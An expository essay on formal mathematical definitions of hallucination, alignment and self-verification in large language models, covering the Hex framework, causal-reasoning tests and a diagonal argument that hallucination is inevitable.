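# Formal definitions of hallucination, alignment and self-verification in large language models, and their use to safety research

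## What a language model is mathematically, and what a definition is for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by sampling from these probabilities. People describe its behaviour in words borrowed from psychology and ethics. A model "hallucinates" when it produces something plausible that is false or unsupported. It is "aligned" when it acts as its users or designers intend, and it performs "self-verification" when it judges whether its own output is correct. These words are loose, so researchers have proposed mathematical definitions to replace them. They want to prove how far an error rate can fall, compare measurements that may now share only a name, and state guarantees precisely enough for an outsider to check.

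The proposals disagree about a good deal, but nearly all of them start from the same description of what an LLM is.

### A probability distribution over responses

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens: fragments from a fixed vocabulary, usually smaller than a word and larger than a letter. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token, called a logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

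$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The operator chooses the number $\tau$, called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

In this simplified example, a model answers the question "Where was Nancy Pelosi born?" and can begin with only four tokens. Their invented logits are 2 for "Baltimore", 1 for "Chicago", 1 for "Washington", and 0 for "I", the start of "I don't know". At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 13.83. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

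| Temperature | Baltimore | Chicago | Washington | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 38.7% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.3% |

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "I" has probability 0.072, "don't" follows it with probability 0.9, and "know" follows that with probability 0.95, the response "I don't know" has probability 0.072 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 6%. Doing this for every possible response gives a conditional probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. Most of the theory treats the LLM as this distribution.

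Suppose the toy model samples "Chicago" as Pelosi's birthplace. She was born in Baltimore, so the answer is plainly wrong, which makes it a fair first test for any definition of hallucination. The model names a wrong city 39% of the time at temperature 1, 21% of the time at temperature 0.5, and never if the program always takes the most probable token. The trained network is identical in all three cases, so a definition has to state whether it applies to one response, to the distribution, or to the distribution together with a rule for sampling from it.

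The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the sum of $-\log p(\text{next token})$ over a large corpus, between one and twenty trillion tokens by Krishnamurthy's figures. At temperature 1, the toy model incurs a penalty of 0.63 if a document continues with "Baltimore" and 1.63 if it continues with "Chicago". The formula has no term for truth, so a corpus that repeated the wrong birthplace often enough would lead the model to give it a higher probability.

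Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training shifts its probabilities, for example by rewarding responses that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Such training might raise the probability of "I don't know" from 6% to 60%, or lower it to nearly zero. The post-trained model still gives a distribution over responses, so a definition written for one stage can apply to the other. Krishnamurthy calls post-training "alignment training". In this common usage, "alignment" names an engineering step, whether or not the finished model acts as anyone intends.

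### What has counted as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more than that of "alignment". In nineteenth-century psychiatry, it meant a perception without an external stimulus. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine translation researchers adopted the word around 2019 for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In 2020, summarization researchers used it in a similar sense, for anything in an automatic summary that the document did not support, even if the addition was true.

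The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) records the field's distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. In both cases a judge compares the output with a document, which makes detection relatively easy in translation and summarisation, according to the survey. When people began asking models questions directly, there was often no document to compare with, and "hallucination" came to cover fluent statements that are false about the world.

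The two senses can give opposite verdicts on the same words. Suppose a user pastes in a biography that wrongly gives Chicago as Pelosi's birthplace and asks for a summary. Under the older sense "Chicago" is faithful and "Baltimore" is the hallucination. Liu and colleagues have a similar case, in which the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might mark that as a hallucination, and a researcher on factual questions might not. (Their own remedy is to define hallucination as a false claim relative to a reference world that the evaluator must specify.)

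Two audits have examined how researchers use the word "hallucination". Venkit and colleagues (2024) reviewed research papers and surveyed practitioners. They found that the share of papers defining the term had fallen steadily since 2021, and that 40% of the researchers they surveyed preferred "fabrication". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classified 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. In 40% of them, the word meant any factual error, regardless of the confidence the model expressed. In 35% it meant a confident or plausible error, in 21% output unfaithful to a supplied text, and in 4% output that contradicts itself.

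The one-word answer "Chicago", given with no document in the prompt, is a hallucination under two of those four meanings, because it is a factual error and a confident one. It is not a hallucination under the other two, because there is no supplied text for it to conflict with and a single word can hardly contradict itself. So about a quarter of the papers use a definition that excludes this mistake.

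Researchers are also divided over abstention, a response such as "I don't know". Kim and colleagues asked 24 first authors on hallucination papers whether hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty. Twenty-three said yes, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, though the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

The same paper instead defines a hallucination as a confidently incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no doubt. The evaluator then repeats the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. The error is a "semantic illusion" if any of these attempts produces the correct answer, "Baltimore", and a "confabulation" if none does. The labels stop changing after about ten rewordings.

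Written in symbols, this definition has consequences that the slogan "confident incorrectness" does not suggest, because it labels the question rather than each response. Suppose the model flatly answers "Chicago" and is never right under any rewording, but once replies "I don't know" when an instruction invites it to. The question then counts as expressed uncertainty, so the flat "Chicago" does not count as a hallucination. Now suppose the model first replies "I don't know" but correctly answers "Baltimore" when the question is reworded. As written, the partition classes this as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the original reply asserted nothing false. Stating the definition exactly makes these results visible, and one can then accept them or revise the definition.

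### Two meanings kept in use at once

Some critics doubt that the looseness is accidental. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that much of the field's vocabulary has both a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, and that speakers benefit from the broad sense while keeping the narrow one to fall back on. They call this "glosslighting" and hold that it can happen without any intent to deceive.

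One of their cases is "alignment", which in policy debate suggests moral harmony between machines and human values. In practice, engineers usually operationalise it through proxies such as a model of human ratings. Another is "chain-of-thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The paper that popularised the term left open whether a network that writes such steps is "actually" reasoning, but described the technique in its title as eliciting reasoning.

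If LaCroix and colleagues are right, a formal definition doesn't solve the problem by itself. It might even make it worse by giving people a more respectable narrow claim to fall back on when challenged. Most readers will take a theorem about a narrow notion called "alignment" to be about alignment in the broader sense. Whether that happens depends on what the definition is meant to do to the word's existing meaning, a question philosophers have already written about.

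### Explication and its four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves a stated purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition of "planet" as an example. Astronomers had no binding definition, kept discovering bodies much like Pluto, and in 2006 adopted explicit conditions, including that a planet has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The new definition kept eight planets and excluded Pluto.

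In 1950, Carnap listed four requirements for a new concept that replaces an old one. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it appears in many general statements (empirical laws, or theorems if the concept is a logical one). And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) uses Carnap's example of "warmer", judged by sensation, and "temperature", read off a thermometer. The two mostly agree about which of two things is hotter, but only temperature appears in the gas laws.

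An explication may sacrifice some similarity to the ordinary concept for fruitfulness. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, for example, and biologists did better by reclassifying them. No explication is therefore "correct" in the sense of capturing exactly what people meant, and several can coexist for different purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap notes. Rival definitions of hallucination are thus not a problem in themselves, but they become one when researchers do not state which definition they use, or quote a result obtained under one as if it held under another.

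A definition from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, shows how the requirements conflict. For each question $q$ there is a set $F(q)$ of canonical responses, and any response outside the set is a hallucination. This is exact and very simple, but the paper counts two cases that few people have in mind when they complain about hallucinations. First, if the set contains "Baltimore" and the model writes "In Baltimore, Maryland", the model has hallucinated, because the definition compares strings, not meanings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Second, the paper calls a response a "procedural hallucination" if all its statements are true but the training data doesn't support them, so a lucky guess of "Baltimore" also counts.

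This loss of similarity is acceptable if the theorems are good. Carnap's test is of limited help in judging that, because he never explained how to count general statements, and one theorem can have endless trivial variants. A definition that counts nearly every imperfect response as a hallucination will also make it easy to prove that all models hallucinate. It seems better to ask whether a theorem gives developers or users new information about the errors that worry them.

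P. F. Strawson raised a more basic objection in 1963. He wrote that to answer a question about an everyday concept by laying down rules for a scientific one is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that many such questions arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once one speaks precisely. Pinder reads Strawson as also arguing that the language used in kitchens and law courts serves purposes that scientific language does not, so a concept built for science cannot simply replace the ones used in those settings.

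Carnap's reply works well enough for a dispute between two benchmark designers, who may discover that they were counting different things. It is much less useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether a program will invent a precedent. The lawyer's question is vague but not confused, and a proof about strings outside a set may not help answer it. Pinder also distinguishes full explication, where the new concept replaces the old in theoretical work, as happened with "planet" in astronomy, from partial explication, where theorists keep using both. Papers on LLMs often define "hallucination" one way for a proof and use it in the ordinary sense in the introduction. LaCroix and colleagues complain about this double use.

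### A definition, a theorem and a measure

Authors often call their proposal a "framework", which can mean a definition, a theorem or a measuring procedure. A short preprint by Gumaan (2025), *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, contains one of each.

The definition is an indicator $H(M,x)$, equal to 1 if model $M$ hallucinates on input $x$ and 0 if the output is faithful to the ground truth, which is whatever the definition takes as the correct answer. The hallucination risk $R(M)$ is the average of $H$ over the inputs of interest. The measure is the rate $\hat R(M)$ that somebody finds on a sample of $n$ inputs. The theorem connects the two. It is a standard result of learning theory, called a PAC-Bayes bound, by which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

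$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K$ measures how far training has moved the model from a starting guess fixed before anyone saw the data, and $R$ and $\hat R$ are averages over the trained distribution of models. (Usual statements of the theorem add a small term that grows with the logarithm of $n$.)

A theorem can be correct and apply to the right quantity but still be uninformative. Suppose a model hallucinates on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the bound is calculated at 95% confidence. If $K$ is zero, the true rate is at most 5% plus 3.9%, or 8.9%. If $K$ is 2,000, the bound is about 105%, which every model satisfies. $K$ is normally large for networks with billions of parameters, and Gumaan calls the bound's use "mostly conceptual".

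A measure can fail independently of the definition it is based on. Someone has to decide whether $H$ is 0 or 1 for each of the 1,000 answers. A reference book is enough to check Pelosi's birthplace, but checking a summary of a patient's notes may take a doctor, and evaluators often use another program instead. *Rigor in AI* (2025), which lists "hallucination" and "value alignment" among the field's contested constructs, treats this as a question of construct validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to. The paper distinguishes this from making a definition specific and from proving results correctly, and cites work that found widespread labelling errors in the test sets of well-known benchmarks.

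If the checking program misses half of the hallucinations, the 5% rate measured on the sample is really 10%, which is above the 8.9% that the bound allowed in the favourable case. The proof is still correct, but it bounds the rate of answers that the checker flags, while the name "hallucination risk" suggests that it bounds the rate of actual hallucinations.

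## The Hex framework: comparing a model's answer with the correct computation

An indicator that is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise does not specify how to compare an answer in ordinary language with the ground truth. In *Beyond Words* (2023), González and Nori of Microsoft Research broke this comparison into steps and arranged them in a diagram called Hex. They used it to define hallucination, misalignment, self-verification and two kinds of chain-of-thought.

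### Two routes from a question to an answer

The first example is to find z = x + y when x is 12 and y is 13. A *concrete state*, written $\sigma$, gives each variable a value. The initial state here has x = 12, y = 13 and z = ⊥, which means "undefined". A *query*, written $q$, is the operation the user wants to perform on the state. Here it adds x and y and stores the result in z.

One route to the answer is to carry out the query exactly, which González and Nori write as $\Lambda_q(\sigma)$. It produces the state x = 12, y = 13, z = 25, and this is the ground truth. The other route goes through the LLM and has five steps:

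1. The user describes the state in words, "x = 12, y = 13". Together with a description of the query, "Solve for z = x+y", this forms the *prompt*.
2. The model encodes the words as a vector, called an *abstract state*.
3. The model performs its own version of the query, $\hat q$, on that vector.
4. The model decodes the resulting vector into words, such as "The value of z is 25."
5. The user reads these words as a new concrete state.

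Steps 1 and 2 make up the *abstraction map* $\alpha$, step 3 is $\Lambda_{\hat q}$, and steps 4 and 5 make up the *concretization map* $\gamma$. With the exact computation, the diagram has six edges, hence the name. It *commutes* if the two routes end in compatible states:

$$(\gamma \circ \Lambda_{\hat q} \circ \alpha)(\sigma) \equiv \Lambda_q(\sigma)$$

The left side means applying $\alpha$ first, then $\Lambda_{\hat q}$, then $\gamma$. The user chooses the compatibility relation $\equiv$ to suit the problem. For a sum, the natural choice is equality, so the diagram commuted when GPT-4 replied that z is 25.

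The letters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are standard in abstract interpretation, a method for proving properties of computer programs. For example, an analyst might replace every integer in a program with its sign and work out that the sum of two positives is positive. In that field, the two maps must satisfy a condition that guarantees the abstract result covers every result the real program could produce. Hex has the two maps but not this condition. There is no reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it, so one must check for each problem whether the diagram commutes.

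### Hallucination and misalignment

González and Nori define both hallucination and misalignment as a failure of the diagram to commute. The two differ only in the relation that the user puts in place of $\equiv$. Under the first relation, two states are equivalent if every variable has the same value in both. Under the second, they are equivalent if every variable has an integer value in both. Three possible answers to 12 + 13 show the difference:

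| The user reads the output as | Same values as the correct state? | Integers throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| z = 25 | Yes | Yes |
| z = 29 | No: a hallucination | Yes |
| z = "a tiger" | No: a hallucination | No: misaligned |

Under these definitions, answering 29 to 12 + 13 is a hallucination but fully aligned. This differs greatly from the usual meaning of alignment, which González and Nori themselves introduce as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. Someone who asks for 12 + 13 intends to get 25. A program that printed a random integer would never count as misaligned under the second relation, and a model that gave the right sum along with an insult would pass both tests, because the state has no variable for politeness.

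The second relation also has a technical fault. When González and Nori discuss the answer 29, they add a fourth variable, w, which stays undefined. An undefined value is not an integer, so the correct state is not equivalent to itself, and a model that answered perfectly would be misaligned. One can repair this by requiring only that each variable have the same type in both states, with "undefined" counted as a type. The answer "a tiger" raises a similar problem. The example allows only integers as values, so strictly no state gives z the value "a tiger", and the user's reading of that output does not exist. Allowing more kinds of value solves this. Both faults are minor, and none of the later results depends on these details.

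Since commuting is a yes-or-no matter, González and Nori also propose to measure how far off an answer is. The user picks a distance $\Delta$ between states, which must be zero when the diagram commutes. If the model's answer is 19, one such distance adds up the errors in the three variables:

$$|12-12| + |13-13| + |19-25| = 6$$

By the same measure, 29 is off by 4, so it is the better answer. But the distance has to fit the relation. Under the second relation, 19 and 25 are compatible, so the distance between them should be 0. Many questions have no natural distance between answers. Nancy Pelosi was born in Baltimore, and Chicago is no more wrong as an answer than Washington, even though it is much farther from Baltimore.

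Problems with many good answers are harder still. González and Nori asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. They take the ground truth to be any code that sketches a unicorn. They note that one evaluator may care about the likeness and another about the clarity of the code, and leave the user to define a suitable measure. Taking their notation literally would work better. They write the set of all states as $2^{\mathcal V \to \mathcal C}$, which normally denotes the set of all *sets* of states. Under that reading, a query can return the whole set of acceptable drawings, and the test is whether the model's drawing belongs to it.

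### Applying the definition to other cases

Hex handles the question of Nancy Pelosi's birthplace fairly well. The initial state contains a person, Nancy Pelosi, whose birthplace is undefined, and the query sets it to "Baltimore". The answer "Chicago" gives a different value, so it is a hallucination. The answer "In Baltimore, Maryland" gives the same value as the query, because somebody interprets the words before the comparison is made. Li and colleagues' string comparison would reject "In Baltimore, Maryland".

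The framework also clarifies the dispute over summaries. Suppose again that the user pastes in a biography that wrongly gives Chicago as the birthplace. The correct computation returns "Chicago" if the query is to report the birthplace stated in the document, and "Baltimore" if it is to report her actual birthplace. The two traditional senses of "hallucination" therefore correspond to two different queries, and an evaluator must specify which is meant to draw the diagram. The best argument for Hex seems to be that evaluators must write down the task and the standard of comparison before calling anything an error.

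The condition handles abstention less well, since a model that answers "I don't know" counts as hallucinating. The natural reading of that answer leaves the birthplace undefined, which is not equal to "Baltimore". The condition also doesn't require a hallucination to sound reasonable or coherent, although the informal meaning that González and Nori start from does. "The sum of x and y is a tiger" would fool nobody, but it counts as a hallucination just as 29 does.

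Under this definition, a user's mistake can also make the model's answer a hallucination. Suppose the user means to ask for 12 + 13 but types 17 instead of 13. The model replies 29, which is the right answer to the prompt. But the exact route starts from the state the user had in mind, so the diagram doesn't commute and the answer is a hallucination. Hex evaluates the whole chain from intention to reading, with the LLM as one part of it.

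The separate arrows could help to locate such faults. González and Nori suggest that prompt engineering works on the first step, from the state to its description, while fine-tuning can change the model's internal vectors and its version of the query. They also say that learning from human feedback works on the final step, but they had defined that step as the user's reading of the output, whereas such training changes the model. Steps 2 to 4 are hidden when the user can see only prompts and replies, and the definition doesn't use them either, since it compares only the two final states. If one network adds wrongly and gets 29, and another gets 25 internally but outputs 29, Hex classes both answers in the same way, even though the difference could matter a great deal for safety.

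### Chain-of-thought in one call and in several

González and Nori distinguish two ways of using chain-of-thought. Both require a query that splits into two smaller ones, $q_1$ and then $q_2$, so that

$$\Lambda_q(\sigma) = (\Lambda_{q_2} \circ \Lambda_{q_1})(\sigma)$$

In *chain-of-thought reasoning*, the user makes a separate call to the model for each part and includes the first answer in the second prompt. The picture is two Hex diagrams joined side by side, with a concrete state between them. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the user puts both instructions in a single prompt and makes one call, which is cheaper. The picture then has only one trip through the model, and nobody reads anything until the end. (Self-verification is another case of two joined diagrams, one for producing an answer and one for checking it, which González and Nori illustrate with a list of politicians supposedly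 born in Chicago.)

They tested the distinction by asking GPT-4 for TikZ code that draws a hexagon with a circle inside it and a square inside the circle. They tried three methods:

- A single request for the whole figure. González and Nori call the result incorrect, although they describe it as a circle inside a hexagon and a square inside the circle, exactly as requested.
- One prompt with three instructions: first draw a hexagon, then a circle inside it, then a square inside the circle. The result had a square where the hexagon should have been.
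- Three calls, with the code from the earlier answers pasted into each new prompt. This produced the correct figure.

The paper concludes that chain-of-thought prompting does not guarantee chain-of-thought reasoning. The drawings show that the step-by-step prompt can fail, but they are weak evidence that separate calls work better, because the paper shows only one drawing for each method and a model that samples its output may draw a hexagon on one run and a square on the next. If the description of the first drawing is accurate, the plain request also succeeded, without any steps. GPT-4 is also from 2023, many generations behind current models.

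The two methods are more similar than they appear in the diagrams. If an LLM writes the code for a hexagon before starting on the circle, that code is part of the input for every later token, whether or not a new call begins in between. The diagram for chain-of-thought prompting omits this intermediate text, even though "chain-of-thought" usually refers to such text.

Separate calls do, however, let a person or program read the first answer and correct it before it goes into the next prompt. González and Nori describe something similar for healthcare, where they say a domain expert needs to define and execute the parts of a problem. In the hexagon test, though, the later prompts included the earlier answers, and the paper reports no check between calls.

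### What the lemmas prove

González and Nori state two lemmas and a corollary about these methods. Lemma 1 is that chain-of-thought reasoning is valid if and only if its diagram commutes, and Lemma 2 is the same claim for chain-of-thought prompting. They prove each in one sentence, by saying that a commuting diagram implies no hallucination or misalignment. This follows directly from how they defined hallucination and misalignment, and they don't define "valid" separately.

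Lemma 1 is false if "valid" means that the chain's final answer is right. Suppose the task is to add 12 and 13 and then double the result, so the correct answer is 50. The first call wrongly returns 29, and the second, asked to double 29, wrongly returns 50. The final answer is right, but the joined diagram doesn't commute because the first step is wrong. If "valid" instead means that every route through the diagram agrees, the lemma is true but only repeats the definition of commuting.

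Corollary 3 states that the two methods produce the same output if and only if the query really splits into the two parts and both diagrams commute. The "if" half is correct when $\equiv$ is equality, since both methods then give the correct answer. The "only if" half is false. If both methods answer 29 to a problem whose solution is 25, they produce the same output, but neither diagram commutes. A correct version would state that both methods give the *right* answer if and only if both diagrams commute, which again follows directly from the definitions.

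The "if" half also needs care when the relation is looser than equality, since two drawings can both be acceptable unicorns without being the same drawing. The corollary writes the two parts in the wrong order, as $\Lambda_{q_1} \circ \Lambda_{q_2}$, which means doing the second part first. Starting from 12, adding 13 and then doubling gives 50, while doubling and then adding 13 gives 37. This looks like a typo, because the earlier formula has the right order.

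A more useful result is that a chain of two calls is correct if the first gives exactly the correct intermediate state and the second gives the correct result from that state. This can fail if the intermediate state only has to be compatible with the correct one. A person might accept two hexagons as equally good, but the code for one could lead the model to put the circle outside it. The result therefore also requires the assumption that the second call treats compatible inputs alike. The Hex framework could have been used to state this assumption and test it on real models.

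Even then, the result would not show that splitting a task improves accuracy. Suppose a task is split into three calls, each right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a single call does the whole task correctly 80% of the time, splitting lowers accuracy. The comparison depends on error rates, which Hex does not include.

The definitions have produced very little by Carnap's test of fruitfulness. The lemmas use no facts about how LLMs work, so they would apply equally well to a calculator or a person answering questions.

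### A correct answer, a reader and a function

Applying Hex requires the correct answer, $\Lambda_q(\sigma)$, which is easy to find for 12 + 13. But people often consult an LLM because they don't know the answer, and for some questions, such as which treatment would suit a patient best, there may be no agreed computation for finding it. The definition may still be meaningful in such cases, but nobody can use it to find errors.

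Software is more promising, because checking a program can be easier than writing it. Automatic tests can reject a faulty sorting program even without a correct one to compare it with. Hex could accommodate this by defining $\equiv$ as a test the output must pass, though passing a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct.

Hex also requires a person to interpret the output as the last step of $\gamma$. This hardly matters for "The value of z is 25", but two readers may interpret a long answer with qualifications as different states, so whether the model hallucinated can depend on the reader. Programmers can avoid this by restricting the form of the output. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) defines an interface in which a map $\alpha$ converts a program's values into a form that a prompt can use and a map $\gamma$ converts the results back, so no person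 has to interpret them. This works only for answers that fit the program's types.

The third assumption conflicts with how LLMs produce text. Hex treats each step as a function, which always gives the same output for the same input. González and Nori acknowledge that a model samples its answer from a probability distribution, but their diagram has no place for the distribution. At temperature 1, the toy model from the previous section answers "Baltimore" 53% of the time. The diagram for that question would commute on about half of the runs, and Hex offers no verdict on the model as a whole. The simplest repair is to replace the yes-or-no condition with a probability. If $y$ is a response sampled for a prompt $x$, and $r(y)$ is the state that the reader takes it to describe, the error rate is

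$$P\big(r(y) \not\equiv \Lambda_q(\sigma) \mid x\big)$$

*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes mathematically how a model encodes text as tokens, learns from data and predicts the next token, and offers this description as a basis for studying accuracy and robustness. Hex treats all of this as part of step 3.

Another remedy is to let each step have several possible outputs. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, constructed a diagram of this kind, separately from Hex. In one route, an idealised person consults reliable human writing and arrives at a set of propositions. In the other, a person prompts an LLM and interprets its possible outputs, which gives a second set. The model is free of hallucination on a question if the second set lies within the first:

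$$P_{\text{AI}} \subseteq P_{\text{human}}$$

Their example is a question about the main inputs to photosynthesis. The human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that names only light and carbon dioxide gives an incomplete answer but does not hallucinate, whereas a strict comparison of states, as in Hex, would count the omission as an error. A refusal corresponds to the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so "I don't know" is never a hallucination. This avoids one of Hex's worst results, but it also means that a model which refuses every question has a perfect record. Because the standard is human belief, a false proposition does not count as a hallucination if the human set contains it.

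Floridi and colleagues' approach handles ambiguous prompts better than Hex does. They show that when two people type the same words but mean different things, an answer is safe for both if it is in each person's set of acceptable propositions.

The Hex framework handles sampling less well, because its diagram shows which outputs are possible but not how probable they are. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so with ordinary sampling every string is a possible output, including false ones. Under a strict reading, the condition therefore fails for every question, although Floridi and colleagues expect it to hold for most. Excluding the least probable tokens helps somewhat, but a model that answers "Chicago" one time in five still gets the same verdict as one that does so one time in a thousand. Floridi and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version as an extension.

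### Later use in tests of causal reasoning

González and Nori offered Hex as a tool for opening up research, not as a definitive solution. They argued that formal definitions and results like theirs are crucial to discussing how to build safe and reliable systems, especially in healthcare and software engineering.

The clearest later use of Hex is by González and Nori (2024) themselves, who tested in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* whether LLMs can answer questions about hypothetical changes. One task was to decide whether 6 divides a given number. A direct prompt asked this about a number such as 10. A counterfactual prompt asked the model to imagine that 10 had 3 as a prime factor while keeping its other prime factors, which makes the answer yes. The paper used Hex's notation, in which a query changes a state and the path through the model should end in the same state as the exact computation.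 This time they ran each prompt ten times, which gives an error rate.

For the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no mistakes on the direct questions but got more than 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong. GPT-4's error rate was low on both.

González and Nori then computed two quantities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, in cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, in cases where both are absent. Here the "cause" is divisibility by 3 and the "effect" is divisibility by 6. The probability of necessity is 1 for the numbers from 1 to 400, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. Of the 267 numbers in that range that are not divisible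 by 3, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 134/267, or about 0.50. González and Nori obtained very close values, 0.984 and 0.505, from GPT-4's answers. On two other problems in the main comparison, about sums of three numbers and the sharing of candies, none of the three models they tested matched both true values.

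They argue that such a test reveals more than error rates do, because small numbers of wrong answers move the results a long way. Their formula for the probability of necessity shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{6 divides } N) - P(\text{6 divides } N \text{ if 3 did not})}{P(\text{both 3 and 6 divide } N)}$$

With no errors, the result is (0.165 − 0) / 0.165, or 1. If 5% of the counterfactual answers are wrong, the second term rises to 0.05 and the result falls to about 0.70. If 20% are wrong, the result is about −0.21, which cannot be a probability. González and Nori found the same pattern when they corrupted the correct answers at random. This sensitivity comes largely from dividing by a small number. Because few numbers are divisible by 6, the formula multiplies the error rate by about six. The multiplier would be smaller for a more common property, so the drop from 1 to 0.70 is a poor measure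 of how much worse the model reasons.

The paper's only lemma contains the same mistake as Corollary 3. It states that a model's rate of wrong counterfactual answers is at most some number $\beta$ if and only if its Hex diagram commutes for all admissible values. But a model that is wrong 3% of the time satisfies the condition for $\beta$ = 5%, even though its diagram does not commute when it is wrong. The proof in the appendix shows only that a diagram which always commutes gives an error rate of zero. The appendix also shows that GPT-4 labelled each answer as positive or negative in place of the human reader, so any misreading by GPT-4 would appear in the results as a reasoning error by the model under test.

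Several follow-ups developed the causal tests, including one by Maasch, Hüyük, Xu, Nori and González that is cited in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). An earlier paper by the same five, *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024), keeps the route from question to model to interpreted answer but corrects a weakness in the measure. Suppose a treatment was necessary for the recovery of patients A and B but not of C and D. A model that gets all four cases wrong still gives the correct probability of necessity, 0.5. Hüyük and colleagues instead count how often the model misjudges necessity in an individual case, so such errors can't cancel out.

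They also used these questions to train models on three tasks: choosing breast cancer treatments, finding faults in power lines and solving a school mathematics problem. When the test covered the same causal relationship as the training, examples with both factual and counterfactual questions cut the average error rate to 42% of the untrained model's, while factual examples alone cut it only to 82%. But when the test concerned a different effect of the same cause, every training method left the model with more errors than before, from 17% more to about twice as many.

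The cancer task is closest to the healthcare use that González and Nori had hoped for. Hüyük and colleagues wrote a simplified set of rules, based on a hospital's treatment guideline, that assigns surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy according to the type of cancer, the size of the tumour and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. These rules gave the correct answer for each case, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong.

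## Hallucination as failure to match a computable function

The Hex lemmas hold for any system and don't limit how accurate it can be. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) looked for such a limit in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They too compare a model's answers with correct ones, and they conclude that no training procedure could produce a model whose answers always match.

### Computable functions and lists of them

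A function is *computable* if some program, given any input and unlimited time and memory, eventually stops and prints the function's output for that input. Addition is computable, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not.

A set of functions is *computably enumerable* if a program can print a numbered list containing a program for each function in the set. One example is the set of functions computable in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues point out that all existing LLMs run in polynomial time, so they belong to such a list. Pieces of text can also be listed, for instance shortest first, and the paper calls them $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on.

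### The definition

The ground truth is a computable function $f$ that gives each prompt $s$ exactly one correct response, $f(s)$. The LLM, $h$, is also a computable function, which means that it always gives the same response to the same prompt. During training it receives pairs of prompts and correct responses, and $h^{[i]}$ is the model after $i$ pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

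$$\forall i\ \exists s:\ h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its response to at least one prompt differs from the correct one. The definition applies to the whole course of training, not to a single response. A model therefore hallucinates even if only one of its infinitely many answers is wrong at each stage, but not if it eventually reaches a stage with no errors, however many it made earlier.

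Xu and colleagues ask whether one training procedure could reach a perfect state whatever the function $f$ happens to be.

### The diagonal argument

Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions:

| | Where was Nancy Pelosi born? | What is 12 + 13? | Is a shark a fish or a mammal? |
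|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Baltimore** | 25 | Fish |
| Model 1 | Chicago | **25** | Fish |
| Model 2 | Baltimore | 29 | **Fish** |
| Function $f$ | Chicago | 29 | Mammal |

We build $f$ by going down the diagonal and replacing each answer in bold with a different one. Model 0's answer to the first question is "Baltimore", so $f$ gives "Chicago". Model 1's answer to the second is 25, so $f$ gives 29, and so on. Each model differs from $f$ on at least one question, so all three hallucinate.

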